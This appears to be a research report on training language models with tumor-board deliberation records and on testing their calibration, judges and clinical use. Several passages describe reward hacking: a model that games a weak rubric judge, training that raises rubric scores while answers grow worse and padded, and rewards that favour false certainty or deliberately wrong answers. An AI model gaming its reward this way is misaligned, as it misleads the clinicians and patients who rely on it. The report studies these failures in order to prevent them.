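Specializing in medicine didn't help much either, since three of the four medical models came last on the single questions. The judge found that 74.5% of HuatuoGPT-3-32B's answers contained a claim supported by neither the case nor the specialist's answer, compared with 11.8% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

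A score of 5 may be an unrealistic target, because separate expert panels often disagree and nobody has measured how a second human board would score on these cases. The model can also score low for proposing a reasonable plan that this board did not choose.

### Format and content

Some of the improvement came from learning to lay out the answer correctly. The judge reads a marked conclusion, and an output without one automatically scores 1. The prompt included a worked example of the layout, but the untrained model still produced 22 unusable outputs. That number fell to 3 after fine-tuning and was 4 after reinforcement learning.

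The untrained model's 184 scores add up to about 291 points. Removing the 22 outputs that automatically scored 1 leaves about 269 points over 162 cases, an average of 1.66. The same calculation gives 1.68 after fine-tuning and 1.88 after reinforcement learning.

| | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the conclusion, all cases | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1.86 |
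| Unusable outputs | 22 | 3 | 4 |
| Agreement with the conclusion, usable outputs only | 1.66 | 1.68 | 1.88 |
| Average over four kinds of decision | 1.78 | 2.11 | 2.23 |
| Drug or radiation treatment | 1.68 | 1.78 | 1.95 |
| Surgery | 1.83 | 2.42 | 2.69 |
| Next step, such as a test or referral | 1.88 | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Clinical trial | 1.72 | 1.89 | 1.84 |

Fine-tuning raised the agreement score by 0.09 overall but by only about 0.02 among usable outputs, so most of the gain may come from better formatting. Reinforcement learning added 0.20, which better formatting can't explain.

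Each version produced usable outputs for a different set of cases, though. If the untrained model tended to fail on difficult cases, its 1.66 comes from an easier set, and fine-tuning helped more than this comparison suggests. Li and colleagues could settle this by comparing the three versions on the cases where all three produced a usable conclusion.

The results favor fine-tuning more in the lower half of the table, where the judge scored four kinds of decision separately and counted only those the real board had made. Fine-tuning raised the average from 1.78 to 2.11. Unusable outputs score 1 here too, but if they were spread evenly over the four kinds of decision, removing them would still leave a gain of about 0.24.

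The two measures may differ because they treat extra recommendations differently. The overall agreement score penalizes a decision that the board didn't make, while the four-decision score ignores it if the board made no decision of that kind. A fine-tuned model that got more decisions right but also added extra ones would improve mainly on the four-decision score.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found a similar formatting effect in models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. It rescored stored answers from four pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after that training. On multiple-choice questions about other subjects, the average gain was 22.5 percentage points under the usual scoring programs, but only 4.0 under a program that accepted an answer wherever the model had stated it, so 82% of the reported improvement was due to format. In a larger pair of models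 with 32 billion weights, almost none of the improvement was due to format. A judge could run a similar check on OpenTumorBoard by reading the 22 unusable outputs in full and looking for a plan.

A model may also learn format first. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that brief training on mathematics mainly taught a small model to mark its answers so that the scoring program could find them. After another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30% to 41%.

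Li and colleagues report a statistical test that supports the gain from reinforcement learning over fine-tuning. They report no test for the smaller gain from fine-tuning.

Even the gains in content may come from learning what boards usually recommend, such as a particular follow-up test for a particular cancer, rather than from learning how the experts reason. Researchers could test this by also scoring each simulated conclusion against the board's decision about a different patient with the same cancer. If training raised that score as much as it raised the score against the correct patient's decision, the model would have learned the boards' habits rather than how to read a case.

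Testing whether the recorded discussions contributed anything would also require a copy of the model trained only on their conclusions.

### How the reward is calculated

For a usable output, the reward in the second stage was:

reward = 0.40C + 0.35DK + 0.25D + 0.10F

- C is the agreement score for the conclusion, converted from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 1.
- D is a weighted average of the scores for the decisions that the board made, each divided by 5. The weights are 1.00 for drug or radiation treatment, 1.25 for surgery, 1.15 for the next step and 2.00 for a clinical trial.
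- K is the consistency between the simulated discussion and its conclusion, from 0 to 1.
- F is the format score, which is at most 1 and falls if the output is repetitive or too long.

Suppose a board decided on a drug and a follow-up scan, and said nothing about surgery or trials. The model's conclusion scores 3 overall, 4 for the treatment and 3 for the next step, and its consistency and format are perfect. Then:

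C = (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.50

D = (1.00 × 4/5 + 1.15 × 3/5) / (1.00 + 1.15) = 0.693

reward = 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.693 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.693 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.72

The maximum reward is 1.10. A well-formatted answer that gets everything wrong still earns 0.22, because the lowest decision score is 1 out of 5. An unusable output gets −0.20 plus its small format term. The reward therefore strongly encourages usable outputs, although fine-tuning had already eliminated most unusable ones.

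With these weights, a good trial suggestion can make up for a bad treatment decision. If a board decided on both, a model with a perfect score for the trial and the lowest score for the treatment would have a D of 0.73. If the two scores were swapped, D would be 0.47. The overall agreement score should catch some of these cases, because it is low when the main recommendation is wrong. Despite its large weight, the clinical trial score fell slightly during reinforcement learning, from 1.89 to 1.84.

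### What the reward leaves out

Apart from its format and length, the simulated discussion affects the reward only through K. If the discussion in the example had contradicted the conclusion, the reward would have fallen from 0.72 to 0.47. But a discussion can be consistent with its conclusion and still be wrong. In the prostate case described earlier, a simulated board could reject more radiation because it misread a scan, rather than because of the previous dose, without lowering its reward, as long as it reached the right conclusion and had discussed every part of it.

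Most expressions of doubt also don't affect the reward, because of the rule that hedging doesn't change the judge's scores. That rule covers "conditional framing" too, but a conclusion still has to keep the board's important conditions to get a 5.

Suppose a board concludes: "Give her chemotherapy only if her kidneys recover, and repeat the scan in two months. We are not sure that the chemotherapy will help." The table shows the scores three simulated conclusions would get if the judge followed its instructions and everything else was perfect.

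| Simulated conclusion | Overall, treatment and next-step scores | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 5, 5, 5 | 1.10 |
| Leaves out the doubt about chemotherapy | 5, 5, 5 | 1.10 |
| Leaves out the condition about her kidneys | 3, 3, 5 | 0.79 |

The scoring rewards the model for learning the condition but not the doubt, and may even reward it for sounding more certain than the board. The instructions for the overall score also treat "uncertainty the panel did not have" as a change to the board's conclusion, which seems to conflict with the rule about hedging. A judge that followed this instruction would penalize a model for adding doubt but never for removing it.

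*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in ordinary tests. If a test gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, a model scores better by guessing.

The criteria for the single questions are better in this respect. An answer gets a 5 only if it preserves both the specialist's recommendation and how certain the specialist was, and leaving out important uncertainty can lower the score to a 3. But Li and colleagues did not use these criteria in training, and they report no single-question scores for the trained models.

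### Testing with the training criteria

The main test and the training reward use identical instructions for the agreement score, and both include the four-decision score. The 184 test cases were new to the model, so it can't have memorized their answers. But it may have learned to write conclusions that the judge overrates, and a test with the same criteria could miss this, especially if the same judge model was used for both training and testing.

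This has happened in other medical training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to satisfy lists of criteria, with a weak model as the judge. Three stronger models then checked the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges who saw the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who saw only the answers preferred the untrained model's.

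*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports more worrying results. Training raised a small model's score on the usual criteria for medical answers from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that the training hadn't used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The reward added up points for many items, so the model could miss the most important decision and make up the points with easy advice. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

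Grouping the items, so that the model earned points only if it satisfied a whole group, raised its score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

OpenTumorBoard has some protection against such padding. The judge compares the model's short conclusion with the board's and penalizes added decisions, and very long outputs lose format points. Still, Li and colleagues have not yet shown that their judge agrees with clinicians. A simple check would be to show doctors unlabeled conclusions from before and after reinforcement learning and ask which is closer to the board's.

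### What a reward for uncertainty would look like

The experiment provides very little evidence on whether a model can learn to reason under uncertainty from deliberation records. The model may have become better or worse at it, but neither the reward nor the test would have detected the change. A training run meant to teach this skill would need a different reward.

The simplest change is to have the model state the probability that its recommendation is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

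reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated probability of being right. The second term is the Brier score. Suppose a model recommends surgery in cases where the board agrees 60% of the time. If q is 60%, the reward is 0.84 when the model is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, averaging 0.36. If q is 99%, the average falls to 0.21. Li and colleagues' reward would be the same for both values of q.

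More generally, a model that is right with probability p and states that probability earns p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chances honestly. The logarithmic rule that Turtel and colleagues used for hospital forecasts suited their task because the question fixed the event to be predicted. It would not work here, where the model chooses its own answer, because the model would learn to give wrong answers on purpose. If the logarithmic rule were added to the reward for correctness, an answer with an honestly stated 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0% would earn 0.

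Damani and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions with some of the necessary information removed. With a reward only for correct answers, its calibration error was 0.37. Adding the Brier term reduced the error to 0.03 and accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that the same reward lowered accuracy on mathematics by about 2 percentage points.

For tumor boards, "correct" would mean that the model chose the same plan as the board, so the probability would describe the board's decision, not the patient's chances. The model would also need to consider other plans. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list three possible diagnoses with a probability for each. It found more of the plausible diagnoses than a model trained to give only one, but its first choice was correct less often (43% versus 55%). A tumor board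 might accept a less accurate first choice, since it can consider all three.

Developers could also reward the model for predicting how board members' votes split, but this would require new data because OpenTumorBoard has no votes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a way to calculate this reward from one rater's choice at a time, using either the Brier or the logarithmic scoring rule.

Developers could teach a model when its advice applies by rewarding it for changing that advice when the facts change. *MedGuideX* (2026) turns recommendations from medical guidelines into small programs that return the right advice for a given patient. It then rewards a model for correct answers about both ordinary patients and hypothetical variations. In recordings of tumor boards, specialists rarely say what they would have done for a slightly different patient. The OpenTumorBoard questions about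 missing information are a good place to look for the cases where they do.

The model could also learn to ask for the missing information. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had to request facts about a patient before recommending a treatment. The model learned to be more selective about what it asked for, and on 142 cases it received a higher reward than the much larger GPT-5.2. This result needs the same kind of outside check as Li and colleagues', because the model was tested on the same reward it was trained to increase.

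Rewarding doubt directly is riskier. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) gives the example of a user asking for a definitive statement that saffron tea treats mild depression. An answer earns 7 points for discussing the trials while acknowledging uncertainty about how well the treatment works, and loses 10 for claiming that the tea is as effective as other antidepressants. These criteria are specific enough to be useful, but *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges sometimes give high scores to generic safety advice and defensive qualifications even when the required content is missing. A model rewarded for sounding cautious could learn to end every plan with "but this depends on the patient". The judge should give credit only if the model names the missing fact and explains how it would change the plan.

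## Testing whether the model handles uncertainty

A model can agree with an expert panel on most cases and still be too sure or not sure enough, or give good advice to the wrong patients. Developers can check for these faults with four tests on cases they kept out of training.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on known outcomes | The model's probabilities match how often events happen | How it handles questions that have no outcome |
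| Script concordance | A new fact changes the model's judgment as it changes the experts' | Whether the experts are right |
| Changed facts | The advice depends on the facts that matter and not on others | Whether the advice was good to begin with |
| Missing facts | The model notices a gap and asks about it | What it would do with the answer |

Calibration comes first because it needs only records of what happened to patients. The other tests also need specialists' time.

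### Calibration on known outcomes

Developers collect questions that later records answer, such as whether a cancer returned within two years of a particular treatment. The lines they deleted from training cases to prevent leakage can supply some of the answers. The model gives a probability for each question, and the developers group similar probabilities and count how often the event happened. Here are invented results for 200 questions:

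| Stated probability | Questions | Event happened | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 12 | 15% | 5 points |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 5 points |
| 90% | 80 | 56 | 70% | 20 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by its number of questions:

(80 × 5 + 40 × 5 + 80 × 20) / 200 = 11 points, or 0.11

The summary doesn't show that the problem is at 90%, where the model is wrong three times as often as it should be. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. The gap at 50% means little, because even a perfectly calibrated model would miss by at least 5 points on nearly two-thirds of sets of 40 questions.

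Developers should repeat the calculation separately for the kinds of patient that panels single out, such as frail people, because a model that is overconfident about them and underconfident about everyone else can look well calibrated overall. Developers should also report the Brier score, since a model can be well calibrated without distinguishing patients who are likely to have the outcome from those who aren't.

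### Script concordance tests

For questions without outcomes, developers can compare the model with a panel of experts. Medical schools make similar comparisons with script concordance tests, which *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes. The test-taker reads a short case with a possible diagnosis or plan, learns a new fact, and rates how the fact affects that diagnosis or plan. The credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

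Suppose a doctor is considering a sleeping pill for a patient and then learns that she drives a bus early each morning. Ten experts rate how this affects the plan:

| Answer | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Much less appropriate | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Less appropriate | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| No change | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| More appropriate | 0 | 0 |

The ten experts would score only 0.77 on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17). A model's score therefore means little without scores from people who took the same test.

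McCoy and colleagues made that comparison in *NEJM AI* in 2025, using 750 questions from ten datasets. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the results for ten models, 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the models at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used in the hybrid Delphi study, scored 52.1%. Models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

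The models too often chose the ends of the scale, as if each new fact were decisive. McCoy told The Gateway, in *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, that 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant fact, which models treated as significant about 90% of the time. Models built to reason at length were especially prone to this, although one of them, o3, had the best overall score.

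These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, a more recent comparison, used a simpler method and asked models to choose among treatments for early breast cancer when the right choice was unclear. The models' first choice matched that of the St. Gallen 2025 expert panel on 54 to 64% of questions. On questions with more than two options, the panel's choice was among the models' top two 77 to 89% of the time. The models often treated the panel's choice as reasonable even when they ranked another first, which a score based only on first choices would miss.

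Script concordance also doesn't test whether a model can predict how experts' answers are split. In the bus driver example, a model that always picks the most popular answer earns 1, while one that answers in the same proportions as the panel earns 0.77. To test this, developers can ask the model to estimate the share of experts who chose each answer and compare its estimates with the actual shares.

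Asking a model the same question several times is a poor substitute for asking a panel of experts. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had agreed on 78% of 180 questions. When older models were each given five differently worded prompts, each model's answers agreed on 83 to 100% of the questions. Treating those answers as a panel's would have underestimated the disagreement among experts.

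A concordance score measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), ten models and pairs of specialists diagnosed patients from a hospital in Johannesburg. More senior specialists then reviewed 20 cases on which the models and the first specialists disagreed most, and their verdicts suggest the models had done better. The models would have lost marks for those answers on a concordance test. But the senior specialists' verdicts are also expert opinion, and 20 cases chosen for extreme disagreement are weak evidence about the rest.

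Developers should at least test the model with a different panel of experts from the one that produced the training records. Otherwise the model can score well by learning the original panel's habits.

### Changing one fact at a time

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, warn that a model's plausible explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. They say that finding out which facts determined the answer requires changing the evidence and watching what happens to the output.

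For each case, developers need one change that should reverse the advice and one that should make no difference. The prostate case from OpenTumorBoard could become:

| Version | Expected advice |
|---|---|
| The patient has already received 71.8 gray to the area | No more radiation |
| The patient has never had radiation there | Radiation is an option |
| He has received 71.8 gray, and his latest scan was on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | No more radiation |

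A model that never recommends radiation gets the first and third versions right. A model that changes its advice after any edit gets the first two right. Developers should therefore give credit only when a model gets all three right. They also need specialists to confirm the expected answers, because the board never said what it would have done for a patient without the earlier dose.

Current models do poorly on the reversing change. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on drug safety. The models averaged 63.6% on questions that applied a guideline directly and 45.1% after a change in the patient's details, and every model did worse on the changed questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on the changed questions, got both cases right in only 48.3% of linked pairs. Models trained for medicine did better but had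 the same problem.

The models were also worse at withdrawing a warning when the reason for it had gone than at adding one when a reason appeared. A developer who tested only whether the model adds warnings would mistake constant caution for good judgment. Training on panel records could make the problem worse if the panels mostly discuss dangers.

Researchers have already designed tests that change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase to a case, such as one saying that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance, and leaves the symptoms unchanged. Which phrase to use depends on the question. Insurance shouldn't affect how urgently someone needs care, but a panel might sensibly consider it when choosing between a cheap drug and an expensive one.

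Developers first need to know how often a model gives different answers to the same question. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) ran each version of a case ten times and counted how often the decision differed from the model's usual one. It reworded the patient's values to varying degrees and, as a check, reversed them. For the three leading models it tested, decisions changed sharply only when the values were reversed. Those models were responding to the content of the values, at least when choosing between two options.

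A harder version of the test has the model propose the change itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had six models try to make a small, medically plausible edit that would change the correct answer to a specified alternative. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25%) worked. In 57% of the failures, the edit was plausible but didn't change the answer. The task resembles answering a doctor who asks what would change the advice, so it is a good test of a model trained on records that contain that information.

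### Leaving out a fact

Doctors often ask for advice before they have all the facts. The simplest test for this is to remove information needed to answer a question and see whether the model detects the gap, but researchers can easily remove the wrong information.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. On the original questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time and reported an average confidence of 81%, with a calibration error of 0.04. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option, now the correct answer, only 19.2% of the time, but its average confidence fell only to 69%. Its calibration error rose to 0.60. GPT-4o chose the new option more often (38.2%), but 43% of its answers were wrong and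 given with high confidence, compared with 19% of GPT-5's.

The result shows that a model can be well calibrated on ordinary questions and badly calibrated on altered ones. It is weaker evidence about how models handle missing information, because the altered questions still included every fact about the patient. A model that worked out the correct answer would find it missing from the list of options, so "insufficient information" would not describe the problem.

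The wording of the new option may matter a great deal. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, also removed correct options but replaced them with "None of the other answers is correct", which was true, and told the models in the prompt that they could choose it.

| Test | Question collection | Models | Chose a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | MedMCQA | GPT-5 | 81% |
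| Afrasyab | MedMCQA | Four newer models | 25–41% |
| Afrasyab | MedQA | Four newer models | 6–18% |

The first two rows use the same collection of exam questions, but the models, the prompts and the new option all differ, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Afrasyab's main experiment is closer to a real consultation. He took 50 health conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good response would acknowledge the missing information, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. Judges from other companies rated 8% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers as unjustifiably confident, compared with 21% of Grok 4.3's, 30% of GPT-5.5's and 33% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

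Even here, the deletions often didn't work as intended. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened prompts and found that 14 were still answerable and 7 asked for rewriting or administrative help. In 24, the message stopped mid-word, an obvious clue that something is missing.

Developers can make a better choice of what to remove by using deliberation records, because the records show which facts changed the experts' minds. In the prostate case, developers would remove only the earlier radiation dose. A good answer would include a question about whether the patient has had radiation there and an explanation of how the reply would affect the plan. The test also needs complete cases, or a model could pass by always asking for more information.

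A related test gives the model facts in stages. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* on such a test of 21 models, using 29 published cases. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the models first received basics such as age and symptoms, then examination findings and laboratory results. With all the information, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But at the start of the case, every model failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses.

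That failure rate is hard to interpret, because the study compared the models only with each other. It doesn't show how many doctors would have produced an appropriate list.

Brodeur and colleagues did compare a model with doctors, in *Science*, and found a more favorable result. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that the model, OpenAI's o1, outperformed physicians, especially early in a patient's care. A reader's critical letter, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, notes that o1 scored 67% on emergency patients at triage, against 50 to 55% for two physicians, and that the gap was no longer significant by admission. A model can omit important possibilities and still do better than a doctor who has the same limited information.

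### Why cautious wording is not calibration

A model that writes "probably" may have learned only that experts often use the word. Developers can check whether the word reflects the model's accuracy by counting how often the model is right when it uses it. If 80 of 100 answers with "probably" are right, and so are 80 of 100 answers with "certainly", a doctor can't use the choice of word to judge which answers are more reliable.

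Models also reproduce such words unreliably. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 expressions of uncertainty, marked at five levels. The models often preserved the original expressions less than half the time, and they had trouble distinguishing neighboring levels. If a model changes "possible pneumonia" to "probable pneumonia" when it summarizes a record, its wording is also poor evidence of its own uncertainty.

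Asking a model to state its confidence as a number makes its calibration easier to check, but the check is still necessary. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct options, a small Llama 3 model reported an average confidence of 97%, while the probability it assigned internally to its chosen answers averaged 28%.

The same researchers added warnings to the original questions that some information might be missing, and criticized the models for staying confident. But the warnings removed no information. GPT-5's confidence fell only from 81% to 80%, and its accuracy stayed about the same, so lowering its confidence much further would have made its calibration worse. A model should become less confident when it has less information, whether or not the question includes a warning.

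### How far to trust a model judge

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a written answer needs a judge to decide whether it asks for the right missing fact. Having specialists judge every answer is expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of such judges. Where researchers had compared a model's judgments with those of human experts, the two often agreed moderately or strongly, but reliability varied widely between tasks.

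A judge can agree well with human raters overall but be unreliable on a particular criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models voted on whether answers to people with symptoms of psychosis were safe. Their majority vote agreed well with human raters overall (kappa = 0.74), but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The vote did no better overall than Gemini alone (kappa = 0.75).

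Model judges seem too generous when rating how responses handle uncertainty. In Afrasyab's study, two independent clinicians rated 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician found that 52% dealt appropriately with the missing information, and the other found that 70% did. The four model judges put the share between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the responses that all four judges approved. The two clinicians agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.47), so a judge can't be expected to match every clinician.

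A judge may also favor its own company's models. GPT-5.5 found unjustified confidence in 14% of its own answers, while other companies' judges found it in 30% of them. This is partly because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model, but Afrasyab estimates that a gap of about 10 percentage points remains after adjusting for that.

Model judges have erred the other way on diagnosis. Bassett and colleagues used three models to score diagnoses from 1 to 5 against the specialists' conclusions, and the models' scores averaged about a point lower than the specialists'. But the models ranked the diagnoses in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.68 with the specialists' scores, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. That panel scored only 30 cases and, like the model judges, didn't see the patients' files.

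Some judges are too strict and others too lenient, so no single correction will work for all of them. Bassett and colleagues adjusted their judges' scores using 330 scores from specialists. A developer can do the same on a smaller scale by having two specialists score a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and reporting agreement separately for each criterion. The judge should come from a different company than the tested model. Its instructions should also cover doubt, which the OpenTumorBoard scoring for whole meetings mostly left out.

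### Comparisons that isolate the value of the records

A good score on all four tests doesn't show that the deliberation records helped. To find out, developers need to compare a model trained on complete records with other copies of the same model:

| Copy for comparison | How to make it | What it means if training on complete records does better |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Leave the model as it is | Training helped, perhaps only with the format |
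| Conclusions only | Train on the same cases and the panel's final advice | The experts' reasons or discussion added something |
| Single-author reasoning | Train on one specialist's written reasoning about the same cases | Having several experts respond to each other added something |
| Records at answer time | Supply similar records with each question, without training | Training was worth more than looking the records up |

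The notes that experts write before a meeting could supply the single-author reasoning. Sometimes an author's conclusion will differ from the panel's, and a test based on the panel's answers would then unfairly penalize the copy trained on these notes. To avoid this, developers can train only on cases where the author and the panel agree, or score the copies on patient outcomes.

The amount of text is harder to equalize because a conclusion is much shorter than a discussion, so a copy trained on complete records also gets more medical text. Developers could train a second conclusions-only copy on extra cases until the amounts match. If the copy trained on complete records still does better, the additional text alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

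All the copies should answer the same new questions. SciConBench, a test of scientific conclusions that includes health and medicine, adds a new set of questions each month, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. A benchmark of panel decisions could do the same.

Nobody has yet run all of these comparisons on expert panel records. The OpenTumorBoard experiment compared trained models with an untrained one. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared training on medical reasoning with supplying it at answer time, but the reasoning was written by a language model. A full study would need about 360 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a copy that answered 60% correctly and one that answered 70% correctly, assuming that the copies' mistakes were unrelated.

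## Using the trained model in real decisions

Most research on whether hospitals can trust a model with real patients has measured concordance, the rate at which the model's recommendations match those of a group of experts. The review *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025) puts agreement between AI systems and tumor boards at 70 to 90% in most reports. It adds that few researchers have tested the systems on new cases as they came up.

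### What agreement with a tumor board shows

Two studies from 2026 did test them this way. At a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India, the tumor board and ChatGPT (running GPT-4 or GPT-5) assessed the same 106 patients in parallel. A full match on the main question earned 2 points, a partial match 1 and a mismatch 0. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* reports 54.7% full matches, 33% partial matches and 12.3% mismatches, an average of 1.42 points. Agreement was highest on whether to aim for a cure (1.74) and lower on which drugs to give (1.40).

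Under this scoring, ChatGPT succeeds when it makes the same mistake as the board and loses points when it proposes something better. It may have proposed something better in Hyderabad, where its recommendation came out as preferable in 21 of the 35 partial matches and the board's in 14, although chance could easily explain the difference.

Two models with the same concordance can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose a board is right about 85 of 100 patients, and two models each agree with it on 80. The first model is right about all 15 patients the board got wrong, so it is right about 95 in total. The second repeats all 15 mistakes and is right about only 65. A model trained on the board's own records is more likely to resemble the second, because it learned from the same mistakes.

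*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of two small models in a hospital's regular meetings on head and neck cancer in Mainz, Germany. The models ran on an ordinary laptop, which kept the patients' data inside the hospital. For each of 17 patients, the board made its decision before reading the models' recommendations. The ethics committee required this order and let the board change its decision only if a model's recommendation pointed to something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

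The board changed one of its 17 recommendations (6%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 29%) after Gemma 3 flagged a scan finding that nobody had followed up.

| | Gemma 3 12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Same aim as the board (cure or palliative care) | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Same first-choice treatment | 6 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Board members' ratings that called the advice potentially hazardous | 25 of 93 (27%) | 14 of 83 (17%) |

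Gemma's score of 16 out of 17 is only one higher than a model would get by always recommending a cure, since the board aimed for a cure in 15 cases. Gemma's advice also received more hazard ratings than that of gpt-oss-20b, which gave no clear recommendation for seven patients and suggested more tests. The models sometimes failed to account for earlier radiotherapy mentioned in the patient's documents, the kind of fact that decided the prostate case.

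Both studies tested general models rather than models trained on deliberation records, so their results are a baseline that a specially trained model would have to beat. The results also don't show whether patients did better, because the main measure was concordance in the Hyderabad study and how often the board changed its mind in the Mainz study.

### When a model sounds like a panel

A model trained to write out whole meetings, as in the OpenTumorBoard experiment, can write "the board recommends surveillance" about a patient whom no board has discussed. One program wrote every speaker's part, and nobody examined the patient's scans. A doctor might still trust the text as much as the recommendation of a real board, where people with different training look at the scans and can object.

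The experiments below show how people respond to convincing advice that is wrong, though none used a model that writes as a panel. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Neither the course nor making the advice optional prevented this harm, and about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

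Citations can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

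The doctors also judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer. In 48 cases, the doctor had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed supportive. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because a doctor who already leaned toward CORA's answer may have read them more generously. Still, the result suggests a risk for developers who supply panel records at answer time, since a genuine record about a slightly different patient could make bad advice look well founded.

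Stating a probability doesn't reliably protect people either. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students choose drugs for patients with help from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw probabilities such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A". Half of each group also saw an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the model was wrong. The harm was greater with probabilities (6.6 points) than with a single recommendation (3.1 points). Khanna and colleagues think the probabilities left students unsure, and students then relied on the explanation to choose, sometimes wrongly.

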